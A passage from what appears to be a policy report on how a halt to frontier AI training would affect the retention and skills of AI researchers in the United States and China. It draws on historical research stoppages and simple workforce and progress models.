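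By 1993 the number of researchers had fallen by about 6.5% in Russia's Academy of Sciences, 31% in industrial research and 35% in higher education, according to Russian government estimates. Dezhina and Graham (2002) describe how many leading scientists took top posts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, while thousands of others gave up science. Most of those without the reputation to emigrate had to find whatever paid work there was at home.

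The financier George Soros responded with emergency grants. Any scientist who had published at least three articles in recognised journals since 1988 could claim $500 in cash, about a year's salary. Applicants also had to declare that they would spend most of their time on research that year, but nobody could really enforce this. The money went out within four months of the announcement.

More than 28,000 scientists received a grant, and the simple eligibility rule made it possible to measure the effect. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compared scientists who only just qualified with scientists who only just missed. For example, someone whose three articles appeared in 1988, 1990 and 1992 could get a grant, but someone whose first article appeared in 1987 instead could not. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so any later difference between them was probably due to the grant.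 Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off and made them significantly more likely to stay in science.

The working paper *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) reports that scientists just below the cut-off for a $500 grant published about 3.5 articles each between 1994 and 2002, and that a grant added nearly five more. About half of the scientists below the cut-off were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and a grant raised that share by about 40 percentage points. That is a surprisingly large effect for $500, but it is uncertain because only 141 recipients were right at the cut-off.

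| Where the scientist lived | Effect of the $500 grant on staying in science | Effect on emigration |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow | None that Ganguli could detect | Fell by about 32 percentage points among those still publishing |
| Elsewhere | Large increase | None that she could detect |

Moscow had better-paid jobs outside science and more funding from abroad, so a $500 grant made less difference to whether someone stayed in research. The embassies and main international airport also made it the easiest place to emigrate from, which may be why a grant prevented more departures there. Soros also gave the best scientists $1,000 to divide among their research teams. These team grants seem to have increased emigration, probably because the extra publications made the team leaders more attractive to foreign universities. If a government paid AI researchers to do publishable work during a halt, foreign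 companies might notice the results.

Western governments were more worried about weapons experts. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid former weapons scientists directly for civilian research projects to keep them from selling their skills to states such as Iran or North Korea. Most kept their posts at their old institutes and worked on the projects part-time. Tens of thousands of people took part. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

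The best evidence on whether this sort of programme worked is a survey of about 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists by Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber in 2002 and 2003. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Syria or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. But scientists who would consider such a job might not take it, and those who won grants may have differed from the others to begin with. American auditors later checked projects in a sister programme run by the Energy Department and found that more than half of the scientists paid had not claimed any weapons experience. A fund for former frontier researchers would also have to decide who counted as one.

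The comparison with AI is weakest on cost. Soros's individual grants cost about $14 million in total. Paying 5,000 frontier researchers a year's cash salary of $0.5 million each would cost $2.5 billion, nearly 180 times as much. Ganguli also notes that studies of grants elsewhere usually find very small effects, because scientists who miss one source of money can apply to another. AI researchers in California would have many other offers, so they would probably respond more like those scientists than like Russian scientists in 1993.

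### Limits on stem-cell funding from 2001

Embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body, but scientists usually have to destroy a human embryo to obtain them. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on lines of cells that already existed. He expected more than 60 lines to qualify, but by late 2006 only 21 did, and some were deteriorating with age. Scientists could still use private or state money to work on new lines, and federal grants still paid for research on adult stem cells. President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

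Many people expected an exodus. Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem-cell scientist in San Francisco, had left for Britain just before the announcement, partly because of the political uncertainty. In 2005 Aaron Levine surveyed stem-cell scientists and other biomedical researchers, receiving 365 and 1,029 usable responses respectively. His *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006) reports that 34% of the stem-cell laboratory heads thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the other laboratory heads.

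California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), a blog post quoting another article by Levine, says that heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their peers to have received a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12% had offers both at home and abroad. The policy probably caused only part of the difference, because a new and fashionable field would attract offers whatever the government did. Levine tried to separate the effect of policy from that of the field's popularity by comparing states. Stem-cell scientists in states with restrictive laws rated their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for age, tenure and other differences.

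Far fewer scientists seem to have gone abroad than the offers suggested. Among those who worked on human embryonic cells, publication records from 1998 to 2008 show only one rise in foreign moves, in 2003. It soon reversed and may have been due to chance. Similarly, far fewer Chinese-born academics left than considered leaving.

Movement within the United States is easier to see. In November 2004 California's voters approved about $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Among the embryonic stem-cell scientists who changed city, the share who moved to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to about 12% in 2006, then returned to normal. Lawsuits delayed the first grants until April 2006, so some people probably moved in expectation of the funding. When Levine asked what would matter most in choosing a new job, 37% of laboratory heads picked the strength of their network of collaborators,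 and 15% picked state funding.

The research suffered more than the scientists' careers. After the policy, American output of research on human embryonic stem cells was about 35 to 40% lower than it would otherwise have been. Furman, Murray and Stern found that the effect faded, and that papers written with foreign colleagues did not decline in the long term. Scientists seem to have adapted partly by collaborating with people in countries where the work was easier to fund. Governments that wanted an AI halt to stop progress as well as training runs would have to forbid the same sort of collaboration.

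California could replace the missing federal money, but no state could license a training run that federal law prohibited. In a national AI halt, the nearest equivalent to California would be a country that had not joined the agreement.

### The pause on gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn which natural mutations are dangerous. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers voluntarily paused some of this work after two teams made a bird-flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. They announced a 60-day moratorium, but it lasted a year.

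On 17 October 2014, after several laboratory accidents involving other microbes, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The government gave no end date, but said it would use the time to write a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. Its director, Francis Collins, said the pause had halted 21 projects and the agency had since exempted ten.

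Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who changed jobs because of the pause. The number cannot have been large, since the 21 projects probably employed at most a few hundred people. The leading scientists had other grants and could continue ordinary virus research in the same laboratories. Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, who had led the ferret experiments, were both still in the field in 2019, when NIH agreed to fund that line of work again. Doctoral students and scientists on three-year contracts were less able to wait, and the pause may have ended some of their careers in the field without anyone recording it.

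Officials had to guess in advance which experiments would produce a more dangerous virus, and an AI halt would create the same problem of definition. Many researchers complained that the first version of the pause covered routine work, such as adapting the MERS virus to infect mice for drug tests. Officials later exempted some of these projects. An AI halt might also start too broadly, and researchers with harmless projects could leave before receiving an exemption.

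The pause is weak evidence of how a frontier company would cope with a training halt, because it affected only one of the many activities in the laboratories involved, and no researcher lost large sums in shares.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the stops on the four features that seem most likely to affect what scientists do.

| Stop | Length | Would the work resume? | Replacement work | Open alternatives elsewhere |
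|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 2 years 10 months | Nobody knew when | Plenty | Very few |
| Nuclear tests, 1992 | More than 30 years | Expected at first, then unlikely | Plenty | Other technology jobs, but none designing weapons |
| Super Collider, 1993 | Permanent | No | Almost none | Smaller accelerators; CERN's new one years later |
| Soviet science, 1991 | Most of the 1990s | Nobody knew when | Small grants from abroad | Western universities; private business at home |
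| Stem cells, 2001 | 7 years 7 months | Possible under another president | Older cell lines and adult cells | Private and state money; other countries |
| Virus experiments, 2014 | 3 years 2 months | Probably, under new rules | Other virus research | Laboratories without American money |

The length of a stop explains little on its own about whether scientists stay. The Super Collider lost all its physicists in 20 months, while Los Alamos kept most of its important groups together through a stop nearly twice as long. The Super Collider's scientists had almost no other work in Waxahachie, whereas those at Los Alamos could work on rocket reactors and old data and were still paid.

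All six stops fit the same pattern, in which scientists mostly stayed in their field if someone paid them to do related work. Stem-cell and virus researchers could turn to related projects, and Soros's grants kept some Soviet scientists in research when their institutes could not pay them. Within a single programme, during the 1958 moratorium, the teams with related problems to work on did much better than the team without any. Only Ganguli's study comes close to proving that the money caused people to stay. The other cases suggest the same, but the stops differed in too many other ways to settle it.

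This makes a compute cap look much easier to manage than a research ban, which would leave most researchers without closely related work.

People also left their field more often than they left their country. About half of the Super Collider's scientists quit physics, and thousands of Soviet researchers left science altogether. The feared mass departure of stem-cell scientists mostly did not happen. Only the Soviet collapse, where pay had almost vanished, sent large numbers of leading scientists abroad. The earlier guesses of modest emigration fit this record fairly well if American companies kept paying their staff during a halt, but less well if several companies failed at once.

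It is less clear how much scientists' decisions to stay or leave depend on knowing whether a programme will restart. Physicists left the Super Collider knowing that it would not be revived. But the end of nuclear testing in 1992 turned out to be almost as final, and thousands of weapons staff stayed because the government still paid them to look after the stockpile. Uncertainty about a restart did more visible harm to recruitment, though the evidence for this comes only from the weapons laboratories of the 1990s, and the end of the Cold War would have put some students off bomb design even if testing had continued.

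Other lessons also rest on one case each. The evidence that a halt loses the staff who organise large experiments comes from Ogle's account of 1958–1961, and the evidence that very small payments can have a large effect comes from Soviet scientists who had almost no income. California is the only place where anyone has measured researchers moving towards work their own government would not fund. The extra movement there lasted about two years, and nobody needed a visa. If only the United States halted, researchers would have to move abroad to continue the work, which would discourage many of them, but a Chinese company or a Gulf fund could offer a frontier researcher far more than a Californian grant offered a biologist.

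## How would American and Chinese expertise compare when training resumes?

After a one-year mutual halt, the United States and China would probably have about as many frontier researchers as before. After five years both would have fewer, and many of those remaining would never have trained a record-sized model. A halt that applied only to the United States would shrink the American advantage fastest. These are inferences, and they are more reliable about the direction of each change than about its size.

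### A simple count

A country's stock of frontier researchers changes from one year to the next like this:

next year's researchers = this year's researchers − those who leave the field − those who leave the country + new entrants + arrivals from abroad

The best-documented factor is departures to China, which ran at about 1.7% a year among the Chinese-origin researchers that Sheehan and Zhuang followed. In the 2019 conference sample they started from, 27% of researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China. At that share, an American workforce of 1,000 would include 270 Chinese-origin researchers. If a halt tripled their departure rate to 5% a year, about 27 would leave for China over two years, compared with about nine without a halt.

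The tripling is an assumption, since nobody has observed a long halt. The 1.7% and the 27% come from data on conference authors, most of whom don't work at frontier companies. The 27% is also out of date. By 2025 the Chinese-origin share of US-based conference authors had reached about 42%, which would raise the loss from 27 people to 42. The example also leaves out people who move to Canada or into finance, and people who join.

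The effect of losing 27 people out of 1,000 depends on who leaves, and nearly everyone who went to China in the Carnegie data became a founder, senior manager or professor. If all 27 came from the roughly 150 people whom David Luan would trust with a huge compute budget, the United States would lose 18% of that group.

### Three halts compared

The next table applies the same calculation to three halts, starting from 5,000 frontier researchers in the United States and 2,000 in China. These starting figures and the percentages, which are yearly shares of the workforce, are rough guesses, though the American departure rates roughly follow the earlier estimates of how many people would change jobs or emigrate. The table assumes that training compute is capped and that employers keep paying their researchers.

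| Halt | Country | Leave the field | Leave the country | Join | Researchers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, mutual | United States | 9% | 1.5% | 6% | 4,800 |
| One year, mutual | China | 9% | 0.5% | 10% | 2,000 |
| Five years, mutual | United States | 12% | 2% | 4% | 3,000 |
| Five years, mutual | China | 12% | 0.5% | 9% | 1,700 |
| Two years, US only | United States | 9% | 6.5% | 4% | 3,900 |
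| Two years, US only | China | 5% | 0.5% | 22% | 2,700 |

A one-year mutual halt is too short to change the supply of graduates, because an American doctorate takes about five years and people finishing during the halt chose AI long before it began. Companies would probably make fewer offers, but they would still want the best candidates for the restart. In the table, about 525 people leave the American workforce and 300 join it. In China, 190 leave and 200 join, perhaps 45 of them returning from the United States. Both changes would be hard to notice from outside.

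Five years is long enough for students to choose something else, as engineering students did when American weapons laboratories stopped recruiting. Any drop in foreign students would also hurt the American companies. Only 31% of the researchers at US institutions in the 2019 sample had an American first degree, and Sheehan and Zhuang already see signs that fewer of the best Chinese students are coming. China trains more of its own researchers and restricts travel by its leading AI staff, so in the table it has a higher intake and almost no emigration. The number of American researchers for each Chinese one falls from 2.5 to about 1.8.

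The number of researchers with frontier experience would fall further than the total. Of the 3,000 American researchers remaining after five years, only about 2,350 would have worked on frontier models before the halt. In China, about 1,000 of the 1,700 would have, plus some returnees who had done this work in California. A research ban would make the losses much larger. If 20% of researchers left the field each year under a ban, the United States would end with about 1,850 and China with about 1,100.

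In a US-only halt, Chinese companies would keep growing while American ones shrank. The 22% intake for China assumes that graduates add about 15% a year and people from American companies another 7%. The ratio falls to about 1.4 in two years. Chinese researchers would also have spent those two years training models, while the Americans would have done no frontier training.

These results depend heavily on the starting numbers. If China has 3,000 frontier researchers today and the United States has 2,500, China is ahead before the halt begins. The falling ratio also depends on the assumptions that China can retain its researchers better than the United States can and replace them more easily. If young Chinese researchers reacted to the travel limits by staying in California after their doctorates, the United States would do better than the table shows.

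Teams are more fragile than the workforce as a whole. Suppose a company's pretraining depends on ten people who each decide independently whether to leave. At the American rates in the table, the chance that at least seven are still in the country and the field is about 98% after a one-year halt and about 13% after a five-year one. In practice colleagues often leave together, so some teams would survive almost intact and others would disappear. Moves between companies would break up more teams.

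### How skills fade without practice

Expertise can fade even among people who stay. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that the world could, in a limited sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. They interviewed designers from the American weapons laboratories and found that physics, drawings and computer programs were not enough to design a bomb. The programs simplified what happens in an explosion, and designers needed judgement to know when the simplifications would lead to wrong predictions. They learned that judgement from older colleagues and by comparing their predictions with real tests. If testing and design stopped for long enough, the people with that judgement would retire and their successors would have to rediscover much of it.

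MacKenzie and Spinardi report that later nuclear programmes were not quicker than the first, although everyone by then knew that a bomb was possible. The Manhattan Project took about three years. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, needed more than five years between deciding to build a bomb in January 1947 and first testing one in October 1952. Britain also had much less money, so a lack of tacit knowledge can't explain all of the delay. Britain still succeeded, which suggests that lost knowledge slows a determined country but doesn't stop it.

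A clearer case came later, from the American stockpile programme. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret warhead material called Fogbank, which a plant in Tennessee had last made in the 1980s. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that the plant had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material did not work properly. Apparently nobody had known that the material needed an impurity in one of the original ingredients, and the new version of that ingredient was cleaner.

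The economist C. Lanier Benkard measured forgetting more precisely in a 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. Aircraft factories need less labour for each plane as workers gain experience. Benkard found that Lockheed also lost about 39% of its accumulated experience each year, so each plane took more labour when orders fell in the 1970s. Layoffs and job changes on the production line probably explain much of the loss.

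| Time without practice | Share of experience left | Extra labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 17% |
| 2 years | 37% | 37% |
| 5 years | 8% | 120% |

The last column uses a common manufacturing rule of thumb that labour per unit falls by 20% each time experience doubles. Lockheed never stopped production for as long as five years, so the bottom row extrapolates Benkard's estimate well beyond his data.

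AI companies would probably lose expertise more slowly than this. Their code, training logs and records of past experiments would survive, and under a compute cap their staff would keep training smaller models. Frontier methods would also stop changing, so what researchers knew before the halt would still be current when it ended. But few researchers have done more than a handful of record-sized training runs, so most have less experience to lose. As a guess, a company that kept most of its people might need an extra month or two to train a record-sized model after a one-year halt, and an extra six to 18 months after a five-year one.

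### What researchers could practise at small scale

Much AI research needs only a few chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains eight realistic AI research tasks that a person or model can attempt on a single H100 in 40 hours. They include choosing pretraining data, pretraining small language models, and training models to resist adversarial prompts. A researcher who did such work throughout a halt would stay in practice at designing experiments and reading results. People who build reinforcement-learning tasks could also test them on small models.

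Running a very large cluster is different because equipment breaks so often at that size. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, during which the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100 would stop about once every three weeks. Engineers who spent a halt working on small clusters would rarely see the failures they most need to know how to handle.

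A compute cap could still allow some practice with large training runs. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and engineers would probably have to deal with a dozen or more stoppages in that time. They would get no practice with problems that appear only after weeks of training, such as a model that slowly becomes unstable.

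Some training methods also give large gains only in large runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input. The design might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Researchers limited to small runs could easily discard such a method. Davidson concludes that such methods only slightly weaken the case that AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. During a halt, companies could not keep checking their methods at gradually larger sizes, and at the restart they might jump to runs a hundred times larger than anything they had tested.

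The size of that jump depends on the cap. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Under the MIRI draft, a typical frontier run after the restart might therefore be up to 100 times the size of the largest practice run. With a cap of 10²⁵, it would be at most ten times the size.

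A limit on results could let engineers practice even more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree to limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Under such a limit, a company could start a large run on its full cluster and stop when the loss approached the agreed level. Its engineers would stay in practice, but the company would also be a few weeks of computing away from breaking the limit.

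### How much people will still matter

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that McCandlish also says better methods let a model do more with the same compute or less. This should make the people who find those methods more valuable. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, attributes most past gains to using more compute, but both claims can be right, since the paper covers more than a decade and Kaplan is writing about recent years. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

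AI systems now do part of the work of finding better methods. In the *TasteVal* study, either a model or a person designed the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and kept the best expert attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less compute (margin of error about 1.2 to 4.4). The model's attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months.

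Those tasks came with a fast and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, was only about half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure. The best experts were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. They began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, which the model Fable 5.1 rarely did. A company needs similar judgement when a reading looks odd in the second week of a large training run. Neither the models nor the experts invented a new method, so the study can't show which would be better at it.

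Models look weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to compare pairs of research proposals. Other researchers agreed with their choices 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60%, while random guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions, but their specific approaches matched much less well. Matching other scientists' choices is an imperfect test, because an unusual proposal could be a better one.

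There is less agreement about how much this speeds up research inside a company. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate seen before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company has already passed that point. She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR had unusual access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would also have given its researchers much more compute.

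Tadepalli models progress as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, where labour can come from people or AI. This gives a rough estimate of how much losing people would slow progress. Suppose the American workforce fell from 5,000 to 2,950 over five years, as in the table, and compute stayed the same. Without help from AI, progress at the restart would be about 25% slower than with the full workforce.

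If AI alone had already doubled the speed of research, the formula implies 3.5 times as much labour, as if the companies had 12,650 extra researchers. If those AI researchers could work without the missing people, progress would be only about 7% slower. If every AI system needed a person to direct it, progress would still be 25% slower. Current models seem to be between these two cases, since they can run experiments alone but are less reliable at deciding which problems matter.

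A halt would also limit how much AI's help with research could improve. IFP, a Washington think tank, cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. That forecast assumes that models keep getting better, but during a halt the only gains would come from better tools and more skilled use. People would therefore matter more after a halt that began in 2027 than after one that began in 2030.

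Companies would keep their existing models even if researchers emigrated or retired. American companies have the strongest models, so they would lose less than Chinese companies if both had to rely on AI to replace missing staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides frontier model development into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, or deciding what to try. AI has replaced more of the engineering than the research, so the models might preserve more of the practical know-how than of the judgement. But nobody has yet tried using AI to rebuild a training team's routine after several years without a large run.

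China is mainly short of chips. In its May paper, Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have "world-class talent" but are held back by compute. The company also campaigns for stricter export controls, which this argument supports. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With that ratio and starting workforces of 5,000 and 2,000, the formula makes American progress 4.9 times as fast as China's. The figure falls to 4.0 after a five-year mutual halt and to 3.6 after a two-year US-only halt. The absolute numbers are hard to believe, because Chinese models are only some months behind. Chinese companies evidently learn a lot from American work, which the formula leaves out. But the formula suggests that losing some researchers would set the United States back less than losing its advantage in chips.

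The American lead might not survive even a short mutual halt. Chinese companies could lawfully train up to the level of the best existing models unless a compute cap prevented it. Catching up may take less compute than a threefold yearly gain in efficiency suggests. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match a known capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, counting the later stages of training as well as pretraining. At anything like that rate, a company several months behind could catch up during a one-year halt. Both countries would then restart from about the same level, and whichever had kept its teams in better condition would have an advantage in the first race after the halt.

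### Whether to keep the teams together

Keeping researchers together would let a country restart quickly, but it would also make the halt easier to abandon. American companies could keep their teams together with cash, paid leave and safety projects. A government could then order a restart, openly or in secret, and have experienced people working on a stronger model the same week. Both effects appeared when the nuclear test moratorium ended in 1961. The Soviet Union had evidently kept its testers ready and could abandon the moratorium with a rapid series of tests, while the United States took more than seven months to resume testing in the Pacific.

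Whether an agreement holds would depend partly on whether a country could cheat faster than its rival could detect the cheating and respond. Suppose inspectors take three months to notice a secret training project, and the other country takes another three to respond. A team that had stayed together might produce a stronger model in four to six months, so it could finish before the response. If its members had scattered to banks, universities and start-ups, the country might need a year or more, and a burst of rehiring would be hard to hide. These times are guesses, but the difference between them is a reason a government that distrusts its rival might prefer both workforces to break up.

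Scattered researchers also take their knowledge with them, to small companies that inspectors rarely visit or to a non-party country with enough chips to use it. Tracking 5,000 people is much easier at five companies than at 500. Safety research would suffer too, because much of it needs people who understand how training works.

The two countries would also find it hard to disperse their teams equally. China can keep its leading AI staff in the country by limiting their travel, and several of its research institutes depend on the state, so it could probably order a team to reassemble. American officials couldn't order a former Anthropic researcher back from a trading firm. Washington would therefore have more reason to insist on keeping its teams intact, which Beijing could reasonably see as preparation for a restart.

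Whether to keep research teams together should probably depend on how long the halt is meant to last. In a two-year pause with a fixed end, both countries expect to train again, and keeping the teams together mainly prevents a chaotic restart. A halt under the MIRI draft treaty could last for decades, and its supporters would see the loss of skills as an advantage, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi thought it could be for nuclear disarmament. Even then, it would be safer for researchers to spread out into funded, monitored posts in their own countries than to go wherever the pay was best.

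Governments could also keep the people together but away from what they need to train a model. IFP suggests that, if AI-run research became too dangerous, companies should move its staff and compute to safety research, new applications and serving existing models. Inspectors could watch the large clusters while the researchers stayed at their companies, and an agreement could ban practice runs above the cap. Each country could promise several months' public notice before it reassembled a pretraining team. This would slow a government that wanted to leave the agreement openly, but it would do less against one that cheated, since people who work in the same building can change projects in an afternoon.

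As AI systems take over more of the work of training models, it will matter less whether a country keeps its research teams together. A country that had dispersed its researchers could still restart quickly if its models could do most of the work with a few dozen people in charge. Inspectors would then learn more by monitoring chips and stored model weights than by monitoring researchers.
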